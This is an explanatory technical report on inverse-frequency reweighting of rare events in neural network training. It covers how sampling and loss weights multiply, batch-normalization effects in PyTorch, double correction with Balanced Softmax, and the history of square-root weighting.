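# Inverse-frequency reweighting of rare events and the overprediction of extreme outcomes in neural models

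## Rare events, training losses and weights

Inverse-frequency reweighting gives rare observations more influence on a predictive model during training than their numbers alone would. Practitioners use it when they care mainly about the rare cases, such as floods, fraud or market crashes. They draw the rare observations more often, multiply the errors made on them, or do both, usually by a factor close to the inverse of the rare group's share of the data. A known side effect is that the model can overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes.

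A tail event is a rare observation, either an extreme value or a member of a rare class. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the data, with its true probabilities.

### Training as an average

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means searching for parameters that make a loss small on average, where the loss measures how far a prediction lies from what happened. Three losses cover most of the cases:

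- Cross-entropy, for predicting classes, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred.
- Negative log-likelihood, for predicting a whole distribution, is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the observed value. Cross-entropy is its special case for classes.
- Squared error, for predicting a single number, is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome.

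Computing the average loss over all the data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, uses a small random subset called a mini-batch. At each step, it computes the average loss on a mini-batch and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. If every observation has the same chance of entering the batch, the batch average equals the full average in expectation, so training on mini-batches has the same objective as training on all the data, though each step is noisier.

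Take 10,000 observations, of which 500 are tail events and 9,500 are ordinary. A 5% tail is a common choice: Shi, Shirali and Narasimhan (2024), in *Boosting Time Series Prediction of Extreme Events by Reweighting and Fine-tuning*, set their threshold for extreme events at the 95th percentile. The average loss splits by group, as Yuan (2026) writes it out in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, with each group's own average counting by its share of the data:

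average loss = 0.95 × (average loss on ordinary observations) + 0.05 × (average loss on tail events)

Ordinary training therefore gives the tail 5% of the total weight.

### Probability, odds and calibration

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A tail event with a probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053; at 50% the odds are 1. Many classifiers work internally with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which is 0 at 50% and about −2.94 at 5%.

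A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) gives the formal condition that, for every p from 0 to 1, the event happens with probability p among all cases that receive the prediction p. Suppose a model gives 9,000 of the 10,000 observations a 2% chance of being tail events and the other 1,000 a 32% chance. It is calibrated if about 180 of the 500 tail events fall in the large group and about 320 in the small one. If the small group had only 160, the model would be overpredicting there by a factor of two. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives every observation a 5% chance is calibrated on average but doesn't help distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones.

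That constant model still shows what a 5% weight does. It gives every observation the same probability p of being a tail event. If its log-odds rise slightly, the cross-entropy of each tail event falls in proportion to 1 − p, and the cross-entropy of each ordinary observation rises in proportion to p. With 500 tail events and 9,500 ordinary observations, the two effects cancel at p = 5%, since 500 × 0.95 = 9,500 × 0.05 = 475, and training settles on the true share. At that point each tail event affects the prediction 19 times as strongly as an ordinary observation does, so training does not neglect tail events even though their total weight is small.

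### Why practitioners want to change the balance

If unweighted training converges to the right answer, any reason to change it must concern how training reaches that answer, how precise the answer is, or how much harm the errors do. All three reasons come up in practice.

Early in training the pulls are far from equal. If a model starts at 50% for every observation, the upward pull from the tail is 250 and the downward pull from the rest is 4,750. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) studied this phase in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. With 60 majority examples for every minority one, plain gradient descent at first improved only on the majority class, and the model recognized no minority cases. It began to improve on the minority class once the majority's gradient had become small. A long enough run can in principle make up for this delay, but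 people often stop training early or compare settings after short runs.

Training in mini-batches adds to the scarcity of rare events, because some batches contain none. A batch of 32 from the running example contains 1.6 tail events on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.05)³², or about 19%, using a formula from Moukpe, Chan and Zhang's *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025). About one training step in five therefore provides no information about the tail. That rate is tolerable, but it can be much higher. In an image collection that Yuan used, the smallest class had 5 of the 10,847 images and was absent from roughly 94% of batches of 128.

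Tail estimates are also noisy because there are few tail events, which no batching scheme can change. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, proved that when events are very rare, the error in a model's parameters shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, a rate that doesn't depend on the total number of observations. Halving the error in the running example would take about 2,000 tail events, and another 100,000 ordinary observations would do little. The proof allows the log-odds to be a smooth nonlinear function, such as a neural network, but it assumes that the data determine every parameter uniquely. Large networks usually violate this assumption, so for them the result is only a guide to the scale of the problem.

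Rare events can also matter more than common ones, and an unweighted loss does not account for this. Steininger, Kobs and colleagues (2021), who proposed a widely used weighting scheme in *Density-based weighting for imbalanced regression*, name extreme rainfall and fraud as cases where the rare values are the ones of interest. Moukpe and colleagues forecast bursts of high-energy particles from the Sun, where a warning lets astronauts seek shelter. Small probabilities can matter a great deal in absolute terms. King and Zeng (2001) note in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that a rise of 0.001 in the probability of war across 300,000 pairs of countries means about 300 additional wars.

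The developers of HRRRCast, a neural model for regional weather forecasts in the United States, put extra loss weight on intense storms because the weather in their training data is weak at most grid points and times. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) also notes that such weighting may matter less when the training data already concentrate on storms.

### Sampling weights and loss weights

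There are two places to intervene. A sampling weight is the factor by which an observation's chance of entering a batch goes up. A loss weight is the factor that multiplies its loss once it is in the batch, so that the average becomes

weighted loss = (1/N) × the sum over all observations of wᵢ × lossᵢ

with wᵢ the weight of observation i. A tail event with a sampling weight of 20 appears about 20 times as often as an ordinary observation; one with a loss weight of 20 appears as often as before and moves the parameters 20 times as far. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) use both at once in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, which trains a neural network to forecast the full distribution of future prices.

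The inverse-frequency weight is proportional to one divided by the group's share of the data. For the tail of the running example, it is 10,000 / 500 = 20. If ordinary observations keep a weight of 1, the tail's total weight is 500 × 20 = 10,000 against 9,500 for the rest, or 51% of the whole. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) instead weights every class, including common ones, by one divided by its own count. Each tail observation then has 9,500 / 500 = 19 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the two groups have equal total weight. The difference is immaterial when the tail is 5% of the data, so this report uses the simpler figure of 20.

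When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the weights depend on how common similar values are in the training data. Shi and colleagues sort the training values into a histogram with 20 bins and weight each observation by one over the number of observations in its bin. Others estimate a smooth density of the target values and give more weight to observations where the density is low. Moukpe and colleagues call inverse-frequency weighting "ubiquitous" in this setting.

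Researchers often rescale loss weights. In the running example, weights of 20 and 1 average 1.95, so the typical training step nearly doubles in size, as if the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters) had been raised. Steininger and colleagues prevent this by dividing all weights by their mean. The tail then gets a weight of about 10.26 and the rest about 0.51. Their ratio, which shifts the balance between the groups, is still 20.

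### Two complaints about rare events

People who say that a model "misses" rare events can mean two different things, and they call for different remedies.

One complaint is that a model's probabilities are wrong. For example, it might forecast a 10% risk for days when the true risk is 32%, perhaps because training stopped too soon or 500 examples were too few to learn the pattern. This estimation error shows up as poor calibration or as a failure to separate risky cases from safe ones.

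The other complaint is that the model never predicts the event, which can happen even when its probabilities are good. The calibrated model above gives no case more than a 32% chance, so an alarm threshold of 50% would produce no alarms, miss all 500 tail events, and still be right 95% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for such data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a method that creates synthetic examples of a rare class, describes a well-known case in which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy on mammography data, while always predicting the majority class scored 97.68%.

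A model that raises no alarms can be made to raise them by lowering the cutoff. An alarm is worth raising when the expected harm of not raising it exceeds that of a false alarm, which happens when p is above 1 / (1 + r), where r is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%. The same model then flags 1,000 observations and catches 320 of the 500 tail events, with 680 false alarms, and its predicted probabilities stay the same. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of published clinical prediction tasks, concludes that many of the gains credited to rebalancing, such as better sensitivity at a chosen cutoff, can be achieved by moving the cutoff of a calibrated model. Weighting by outcome also makes predictions exceed 50% more often, but it does so by raising the probabilities themselves.

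Moving a cutoff does nothing for probabilities that are wrong to begin with, and here a result from statistics seems to favor the reweighters. King and Zeng showed that logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, can underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. The intuition runs as follows. Thousands of ordinary cases show clearly how far their range extends toward the events. A handful of events does not show how far theirs extends toward the ordinary cases, because the lowest value in a small sample usually lies above the lowest value in the population. The fitted boundary ends up too close to the events. For a simple case with one input of known effect, they approximate the bias in the model's constant term as

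bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (n × π × (1 − π))

where n is the number of observations and π the average probability of the event. The result is negative whenever π is below one half. For the running example it is −0.45 / 475, or about −0.001 on the log-odds scale, which lowers a 5% probability by less than a two-hundredth of a percentage point. With 20 events in 1,000 observations the bias is some 26 times as large. Allison (2012) draws the practical lesson in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*: the trouble is the small number of events and not their rarity, so 20 events in 1,000 are a problem while 200 in 10,000, the same share, may be fine.

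In ordinary logistic regression, the average predicted probability exactly equals the observed share of events, because of the same balance of pulls that held the constant model at 5%. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that the individual predictions were too spread out, with small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The estimator that King and Zeng prefer accepts some bias in exchange for a smaller typical error, and its average prediction was too high. In the worst scenario, with 500 observations and a 5% event rate, that average exceeded the observed share by 38.8%.

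King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with more parameters, including neural networks, so the tiny figure for the running example may not apply to a large network. But the bias they describe comes from having few events, and the example still has 500 events when each is given a weight of 20.

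## How sampling weights and loss weights multiply

If a weight of 20 on the tail is applied in both the sampling and the loss, the effective weight is 400. This mistake is easy to miss because the code for building batches and the code for computing the loss are usually in different parts of a program.

### The product rule

Suppose a training program fills each place in a batch independently, picking observation i with a probability proportional to its sampling weight sᵢ. If S is the sum of all the sampling weights, that probability is sᵢ / S. The program then multiplies the observation's loss by its loss weight lᵢ and averages over the batch. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the observation's loss, which describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes. A draw of observation i contributes lᵢ × gᵢ, so the expected contribution of one draw is

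expected gradient = the sum over all observations of (sᵢ / S) × lᵢ × gᵢ = (1/S) × the sum of sᵢ × lᵢ × gᵢ

Every position in the batch has this expectation, and so does the batch average. The factor 1/S is the same for all observations, so it changes only the step size. How much one observation counts relative to another depends on its effective weight, sᵢ × lᵢ. In their price-forecasting network, Dumitrescu and colleagues set both the sampling weight and the loss weight to the square root of the inverse-frequency weight, so that their product is the full inverse-frequency weight.

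In the running example, ordinary observations always have a weight of 1, so a tail with effective weight e makes up 500e / (500e + 9,500) of the training objective.

| Tail's sampling weight | Tail's loss weight | Effective weight | Average tail events in a batch of 32 | Tail's share of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 16.4 | 51% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.6 | 51% |
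| 20 | 20 | 400 | 16.4 | 95% |
| 20 | 1/20 | 1 | 16.4 | 5% |

If the sampling weight and the loss weight are both 20, each tail event has an effective weight of 400, so the 500 tail events count as much as 200,000 ordinary observations. The 9,500 actual ordinary observations then make up less than 5% of the objective, about the share the tail events had before reweighting.

### Importance sampling

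The last row of the table is importance sampling, which draws rare events more often and divides their loss by the same factor, leaving the objective unchanged. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives the general form. If a group makes up a share f of the sample and a share a of the population, a loss weight of a/f restores the population's objective. A sampling weight of 20 raises the tail's share of the draws to 51.3%, so the exact loss weights are 0.05 / 0.513 = 0.0975 for tail events and 0.95 / 0.487 = 1.95 for the rest. These weights have the same 1 to 20 ratio as in the table and keep the average step at its original size.

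Importance sampling is meant to make the gradient less noisy, but whether it does depends on the stage of training. In the constant model, most of the noise near the 5% solution comes from the tail, because each tail event's gradient is 19 times as large as an ordinary observation's. By An and colleagues' variance formula, importance sampling with a factor of 20 cuts the gradient's variance there by a factor of about 5.3, as much as a batch 5.3 times as large would. At a starting point of 50%, all observations have gradients of equal size, and the same scheme raises the variance about 5.5 times because it takes about half the draws from a group that accounts for 5% of the objective.

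### When the loss weight cancels

The product rule assumes that the program divides the batch's weighted loss by something fixed, such as the number of observations. Some programs divide by the sum of the batch's loss weights instead:

batch loss = (sum of lᵢ × lossᵢ) / (sum of lᵢ)

In a batch of one, lᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a tail event with a loss weight of 20 counts the same in the update as an ordinary observation. In a very large batch, the sum of the weights hardly varies from batch to batch, so dividing by it is like dividing by a constant, and the loss weight has its full effect.

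Most real batches fall in between. If a batch of size B contains K tail events with a loss weight of 20, their share of that batch's loss weight is 20K / (19K + B). Averaging this over the random values of K, with ordinary sampling, gives the tail's share of the expected gradient:

| Batch size | Tail's share | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 26% | 6.6 |
| 32 | 43% | 14.3 |
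| 128 | 49% | 18.5 |
| very large | 51% | 20 |

People often change the batch size only to fit a model into memory, but this can also change what the model learns to predict. Batch size doesn't alter the effect of a sampling weight, which acts before any averaging. If the sampling weight and the loss weight are both 20, the effective weight rises from 20 at batch size one towards 400 as the batch grows. Dumitrescu and colleagues also divide by the batch's summed weights, so their effective weight approaches the full inverse-frequency weight they aim for only in large batches.

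The divisor for the average loss depends on the software and, in PyTorch, on the label format. According to the documentation of *CrossEntropyLoss*, PyTorch's standard classification loss, the function by default divides by the summed weights of the batch if each label is a single class. If each label is a set of class probabilities, as when someone blends two labels, it divides by the number of observations. Switching label formats therefore changes the effective weight even if the class weights stay the same. TensorFlow normally divides by the number of elements, and Keras' *Losses* describes the same default.

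PyTorch's rule has puzzled users on the library's forum. In *Weird Behavior in CrossEntropyLoss*, a user found that class weights had no effect at batch size one and wondered whether this was a bug. In *Weird (?) reduction behavior of CrossEntropyLoss + Weights*, Peppermint had a batch of 24 observations, one with a weight of 55 and the others with a weight of 1. Peppermint expected the function to divide by 24, but it divided by 78, the sum of the weights. In *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, Philipp asked why the function does not normalize over the whole data set, which is the natural choice when the weights are meant to balance that data set. A user who wants this can have PyTorch sum the losses and then divide the sum by a constant.

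Dividing by the sum of the batch's loss weights evens out the training steps. In a batch of 32, the loss weights add up to 32 if there are no tail events and to 127 if there are five. Dividing both sums by 32 gives the second batch about four times the total weight of the first. Dividing by the summed weights removes that variation, but makes the correction weaker and less predictable.

### Double correction in image classification

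Image classification has a documented case of correcting twice. Researchers in that field often train on collections where a few classes have thousands of images and many have a handful, then test on equal numbers from every class. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, proposed a loss for this setting, Balanced Softmax. An ordinary classifier computes a score ηⱼ for each class j and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^ηⱼ by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Balanced Softmax brings in nⱼ, the number of training images in class j:

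training probability of class j = nⱼ × e^ηⱼ / (the sum over all classes i of nᵢ × e^ηᵢ)

At test time the classifier leaves out the class counts. They accounted for how common each class was in training, so the scores alone give probabilities suited to a test set where the classes are equally common. In the running example, leaving out the counts multiplies the tail's odds by 9,500 / 500 = 19, as drawing equal numbers from both groups would.

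Adding class-balanced sampling, which draws equal numbers from every class, applies the factor to the tail a second time, because the loss weights still use the class counts from the original data. A model flexible enough to match the frequencies in its batches ends up with tail odds 19 × 19 = 361 times the original ones.

Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient of the classifier's last layer. Balanced sampling by itself gives each image a weight proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of its class. Late in training, when the loss is close to zero, Balanced Softmax gives an image of class i a probability of belonging to a wrong class j that is about nⱼ / nᵢ times the ordinary softmax probability. Substituting this into the condition that the gradients sum to zero changes the weight from 1/n to 1/n², which they call "over-balance".

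One step in the derivation is only approximate. For images of class j, it replaces one minus the balanced probability with one minus the ordinary probability, because both probabilities approach 1. But the gradient depends on the gap between the probability and 1, and in the running example that gap is about 19 times as large for a tail event under Balanced Softmax. The weighting does shift toward the tail, but the weight is not exactly 1/n².

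The factor of 361 applies when the classes overlap. If a classifier can separate the training images perfectly, changing the sampling does not necessarily change the solution that training converges to. Ren and colleagues therefore attribute the bias toward rare classes to the optimization path, which they think can lead to local minima that favor those classes.

They measured the effect on long-tailed versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10-LT with 10 classes and CIFAR-100-LT with 100. They first trained the network on unweighted data, then retrained only its last layer with the corrections. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, and the figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

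| Data and imbalance factor | Balanced Softmax | With class-balanced sampling | With learned sampling rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 200 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| 10 classes, 100 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| 10 classes, 10 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| 100 classes, 200 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| 100 classes, 100 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 50.8 |
| 100 classes, 10 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 63.0 |

Correcting twice was about three points worse on the 100-class data at the two higher imbalances, but one or two points better on the 10-class data. In theory, correcting twice overcorrects. It may have helped on the 10-class data because the network, having learned the rare classes from so few images, still predicted them too seldom after one correction, and the second correction happened to offset this. At an imbalance of 200, the smallest class had 25 images in the 10-class data but about two in the 100-class data, which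 left far fewer examples to reweight. Summed over the test set, the doubly corrected models' predicted probabilities clearly favored the rare classes, most of all on the 100-class data.

The last column shows Ren and colleagues' remedy, which learns the sampling rate of each class. After each trial step, the method adjusts the rates to lower the loss on a class-balanced set of training images. With an ordinary softmax loss, the learned rates were close to 1 for rare classes and close to 0 for common ones. With Balanced Softmax they were much more even, with a variance of 0.03 compared with 0.13. That fits the product rule, since a loss that already corrects for frequency needs little further correction from sampling.

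Later work built on the loss more than on the warning. Ren later developed a regression counterpart, Balanced MSE, which Moukpe and colleagues used as a baseline for their solar-particle forecasts. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) notes that adjusting the scores after training is redundant if the loss already made the same kind of additive adjustment, as Balanced Softmax does. "Redundant" seems too mild, because two full-strength adjustments add on the log-odds scale, so the tail's odds are multiplied by the factor twice here too. Yet the survey also reports gains of roughly 4% in balanced accuracy from adding such corrections to models trained with reweighted losses. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, so it can rise while the probabilities get worse.

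### Why the two methods train differently

A sampling weight of 20 and a loss weight of 20 give the same expected gradient, apart from the overall step size. They differ in how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. On average, half of a resampled batch is tail events, while about one in five loss-weighted batches of 32 has none. For the constant model near its new solution of 51%, An and colleagues' formula gives the loss-weighted gradient about 5.3 times the variance of the resampled one, after rescaling both to the same average step. A loss-weighted batch would need about 170 observations to match the gradient variance of a resampled batch of 32.

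That noise can push training out of a good solution. An and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has a single parameter and two groups of data, where each group's loss is a valley, one with its lowest point at −1 and the other at 1. The second group is 60% of the population, which makes 1 the better solution, but only 10% of the sample, so its loss needs a weight of 6. With one observation per step, their condition for training to remain stable at the better solution simplifies to

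learning rate × loss weight ≤ 2

Resampling needs no loss weight, so it works with any learning rate up to 2, while reweighting requires a learning rate below a third. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that started at 1.1 fell into the worse valley after a few steps, and a resampled run that started at 2 stayed near the bottom of the better valley. If the running example had losses of this shape, its rescaled tail weight of 10.26 would lower the limit for reweighting to about 0.2. Averaging over larger batches raises the limit. Lowering the learning rate did not always help. In a variant with straight-sided valleys, the reweighted run left the better valley even at a learning rate of 0.12.

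Real networks have many parameters and seldom such neatly separated valleys, so the experiments are better evidence than the toy model. An and colleagues predicted which clients of a bank would take up a deposit, using data on 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random client who subscribed above a random one who didn't. Averaged over ten runs, the score was 0.928 without any correction, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.952 with oversampling. However, training lasted only five passes over the data, and a pass over an oversampled set contains more batches, so part of the gap may come from longer training. This is less of a concern in a second experiment, on house prices in California, which ran for 400 passes. The squared error under oversampling was 12 to 15% lower than under loss weights, and it varied less between runs. Both experiments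 used the optimizer Adam, which adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, while the theory covers only plain stochastic gradient descent.

Ren and colleagues did not find the same consistent advantage. They trained whole networks with an ordinary softmax, using either class weights in the loss or class-balanced sampling. On the 10-class data with an imbalance of 200, loss weights scored 72.5% and sampling 68.3%. On the 100-class data, sampling scored 37.8% and loss weights 36.7%, both below the 41.0% from training with no correction.

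Oversampling has its own weakness, which is that it repeats the same rare events. With a sampling weight of 20, each tail event comes up about ten times in 10,000 draws, while about 60% of the ordinary observations never come up. The network therefore has many chances to memorize the same 500 events, including their accidental details, and trains on less varied ordinary data. Ren and colleagues found signs of this in a network's learned features, the internal description of an image that its last layer uses. On the 10-class data with an imbalance of 200, a last layer trained with balanced sampling reached 76.6% accuracy using features from ordinary training, but only 64.0% using features from balanced sampling.

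The most direct comparison comes from climate modeling. Yang and Gerber (2026), in *Overcoming Set Imbalance in Data-Driven Parameterization*, trained networks to reproduce the part of a climate model that estimates how gravity waves, which are too small for the model's grid, push on the large-scale winds. The networks did worst on columns of air where the wind differs greatly between levels, and such columns are rare: the gap between the strongest and weakest wind was 100 to 200 meters per second in 12.4% of the data and above 200 in 0.0065%. Yang and Gerber weighted each column by how rare its wind range was, so the weights depended on an input to the network and not on what it had to predict. They sorted the ranges into 100 bins and gave each bin the weight

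weight = (1 − t) + t × (count per bin if all bins were equal) / (actual count in the bin)

At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 every bin counts equally. The experiments used six values of t from 0.05 to 0.60, with the same weights used either to resample the data or to multiply the loss. Because the loss was divided by the batch size, no part of the weight cancelled.

They ran both versions on four networks: two designs, each at two sizes, about 350,000 and 700,000 parameters. Resampling clearly caused memorization in the larger network of the more accurate design. Its errors on windy columns fell sharply in the training data but rose above the unweighted network's in new data, and they rose more for larger t. Loss weights did not cause this problem, and they slightly improved that network at three of the six values of t. In the other three networks, both methods usually gave modest gains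 in the tail with little or no increase in error elsewhere, and neither was clearly better.

Only one of the four networks gives evidence that loss weights protect against memorizing. Sampling weights and loss weights have the same expected objective, so both favor a close fit to the rare columns equally. Loss weights make the training steps noisier, which may make an exact fit harder to reach, though Yang and Gerber did not test that explanation. The best value of t also followed no pattern, which suggests that chance differences between runs were about as large as the gains. When they ran the climate model for 40 simulated years with the retrained networks, its climate did not differ significantly from its climate with the unweighted networks.

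With both methods, the formula can give enormous weights to nearly empty bins. Yang and Gerber capped the weights in their study. With t = 0.6 and a cap of 500, the columns above 200 meters per second went from 0.0065% of the original data to 3.45% of the rebalanced data, a roughly 500-fold increase, although there were too few of them to learn from reliably. A cap of 100 limited them to 0.73% and left the share of the 100 to 200 range almost the same, at about 33%.

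Every batch can include a rare event without any observation being repeated. Moukpe and colleagues sort the observations by target value, divide the sorted list into as many equal groups as a batch has places, and fill each batch with one random member of every group. If the tail events in the running example are the 500 largest values, 20 groups of 500 produce batches of 20 that each contain exactly one tail event. Each observation still appears once per pass, so the sampling weight stays at 1 and adding a loss weight does not square the reweighting. The batches also solve the normalization problem. With a loss weight of 20 on the tail, the weights in every batch add up to 39, so the tail's share is 20 / 39, or 51%, whether the program divides by that sum or by the batch size.

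The measured benefit was small. On one of their solar data sets, going back to ordinary random batches raised the error from 0.313 to 0.333, and replacing their weighting function with plain inverse-frequency weights raised it to 0.362. This error is the average of the error on all cases and the error on rare ones. About 1.9% of the data were rare, so a batch of 2,400 observations held about 46 rare cases, and batches without rare cases can't explain the first difference. If that difference was not chance across the five runs, it more likely came from a steadier supply of the very rarest values.

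## Why weights are scaled by a square root

Many weighting schemes use the square-root weight, which is √20, or about 4.47, for the tail of the running example. Some of these schemes rebalance the data fully and others only partly, and the formula alone doesn't show which.

The price-forecasting network of Dumitrescu and colleagues applies the full inverse-frequency weight, because it uses the square root in both the sampling and the loss. For a weight of 20, each factor is about 4.47, and the two multiply to 20. They justify the square root with this arithmetic.

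Other practitioners use the square root in only one place, as a compromise between no correction and a full one. The 500 tail events then count as much as 2,236 ordinary observations and, alongside the 9,500 actual ordinary observations, make up 19% of the objective.

The double scheme is easy to confuse with the compromise, which uses the square root only once. If someone copies the double scheme and later switches off the weighted sampling, the tail's share falls from 51% to 19%. Anyone who wants the compromise but applies the root to both the sampling and the loss gets the full correction instead. Splitting the compromise between them would require the fourth root, about 2.11, in each.

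### What a smaller exponent buys

Both uses belong to one family:

weight = frequency^(−a)

The exponent a applies to the effective weight, which is the product of any sampling and loss weights. If ordinary observations have a weight of 1, the tail's effective weight is 20^a.

| Exponent a | Tail's effective weight | Tail's share of the objective | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 10,000 |
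| 0.5 | 4.47 | 19% | 7,060 |
| 1 | 20 | 51% | 1,815 |
| 2 | 400 | 95% | 549 |

The effective sample size in the last column measures how much precision the unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If every observation carries independent noise of the same size, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over a smaller sample, whose effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In a sample of 10,000 with 500 observations in the tail, a tail weight of 20 and a weight of 1 elsewhere make the weights sum to 19,500 and their squares to 209,500, so the effective sample size is about 1,815. The standard error is then about 2.3 times as large as without weights. If the tail weight is the square root of 20 instead, the standard error is only 19% larger than without weights. At a tail weight of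 400, the effective sample size is close to 500 because the tail observations carry almost all the weight.

This loss of precision affects what the model estimates from all the data together, such as patterns that ordinary and extreme days share. It indicates little about precision within the tail, because the tail contains 500 events however they are weighted.

A smaller exponent also distorts probabilities less. The constant model's forecast equals the tail's share of the objective, so for a 5% event it is 19% with the root and 51% with the full weight. The root still inflates the forecast almost fourfold, so it is a poor choice when the raw probabilities need to be right.

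Square-root weights put less emphasis on the tail, which makes up 19% of the objective instead of the 51% it has under full inverse-frequency weights. If a network is slow to learn the tail, the smaller share gives it a weaker training signal there. An exponent of one half is not a special value, since the effective sample size falls smoothly from about 8,300 at a = 0.4 to about 5,650 at a = 0.6.

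### How the root became a habit

An influential early use was in word2vec, a program that learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, discarded each occurrence of a word with probability

1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text keeps about 3% of its occurrences, and one that makes up 0.1% keeps 10%. A ratio of 10 to 1 between them shrinks to about 3 to 1. Words rarer than the threshold lose nothing.

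"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" argues that a model learns little from common words. It learns more from seeing "France" near "Paris" than near "the", and the vector of a frequent word barely changes after several million examples. The paper uses a square-root formula because it thins out common words heavily while keeping words in the same order of frequency, and says the formula was chosen "heuristically".

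With thinning, one training method's accuracy on a test of word analogies rose from 47% to 55%, and its training time fell from 41 to 21 minutes. Another method's accuracy rose from 59% to 60%, and its training time fell from 38 to 14 minutes. But these tests compared thinning with no thinning, so they can't show that a square root is better than some other power.

Mikolov and colleagues did compare powers in a different part of the program, which draws random words to serve as wrong answers. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4 (a = 0.25 in the notation above) worked clearly better than drawing them in proportion to frequency itself or drawing all words with equal probability.

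The root moved to images with Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, who trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The most common hashtag in their larger vocabulary appeared more than a million times as often as the rarest. They cited the word2vec work as their motive and repeated each picture according to its rarest hashtag, by the factor

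max(1, √(t / f))

Mahajan and colleagues also tried the version without the root, which is meant to make all hashtags equally frequent. To compare the two, they kept each trained network fixed and fitted a new last layer to ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Both versions beat natural sampling by 5 to 6%. The root had no clear advantage over full balancing, although they used it in all their other experiments. Replacing the last layer discards the hashtag probabilities, so any distortion of them could not affect the result.

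A year later, *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) stated that recent work had found that inverse-frequency weights performed poorly and had used the square root instead. It cited the word2vec and hashtag papers, but their results don't fully support that claim. The hashtag paper had measured about the same gain from both weightings, and the word2vec paper had not tried the full correction for its thinning.

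Cui and colleagues wanted something better founded. They reasoned that new examples of a class increasingly resemble those already collected. Suppose a class has room for N distinct examples, and each new one either duplicates old material entirely or adds a full unit. The expected number of distinct examples among n is then

effective number = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1) / N

and each class gets a weight of one over its effective number. This is a different quantity from the effective sample size above, as they point out. Classes much smaller than N get nearly the inverse-frequency weight, while all classes much larger than N get about the same weight. The formula in effect puts a soft cap on the counts. In the running example, the tail's weight relative to an ordinary observation is about 2.5 if N is 1,000 and 12.6 if N is 10,000.

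N is unknown in practice, so β was tuned on each data set. On the long-tailed 10-class images, the best value was always 0.9999, the closest to inverse frequency of the values tried. On the 100-class images, the best value depended on the imbalance. There, weighting an ordinary softmax loss with β = 0.9999 lowered the error rate from 44.3% to 42.9% at an imbalance of 10, but raised it from 65.2% to 74.5% at an imbalance of 200.

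They attribute the difference to the narrowness of the 100 classes, which should leave fewer distinct examples in each. Their appendix casts doubt on this, because strong weights still raised the error from 57.9% to 68.8% at an imbalance of 200 when they merged the 100 classes into 20 broad ones. A simpler explanation is that the rarest classes had too few images to support a large weight. The formula is still used. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), a language-model project, adopts it as a smooth variant of inverse frequency.

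Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) made the clearest early comparison of exponents in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They drew each class with a probability proportional to its size raised to the power q, which corresponds to a = 1 − q. Their version of ImageNet had 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

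| Sampling | Exponent a | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Square-root | 0.5 | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
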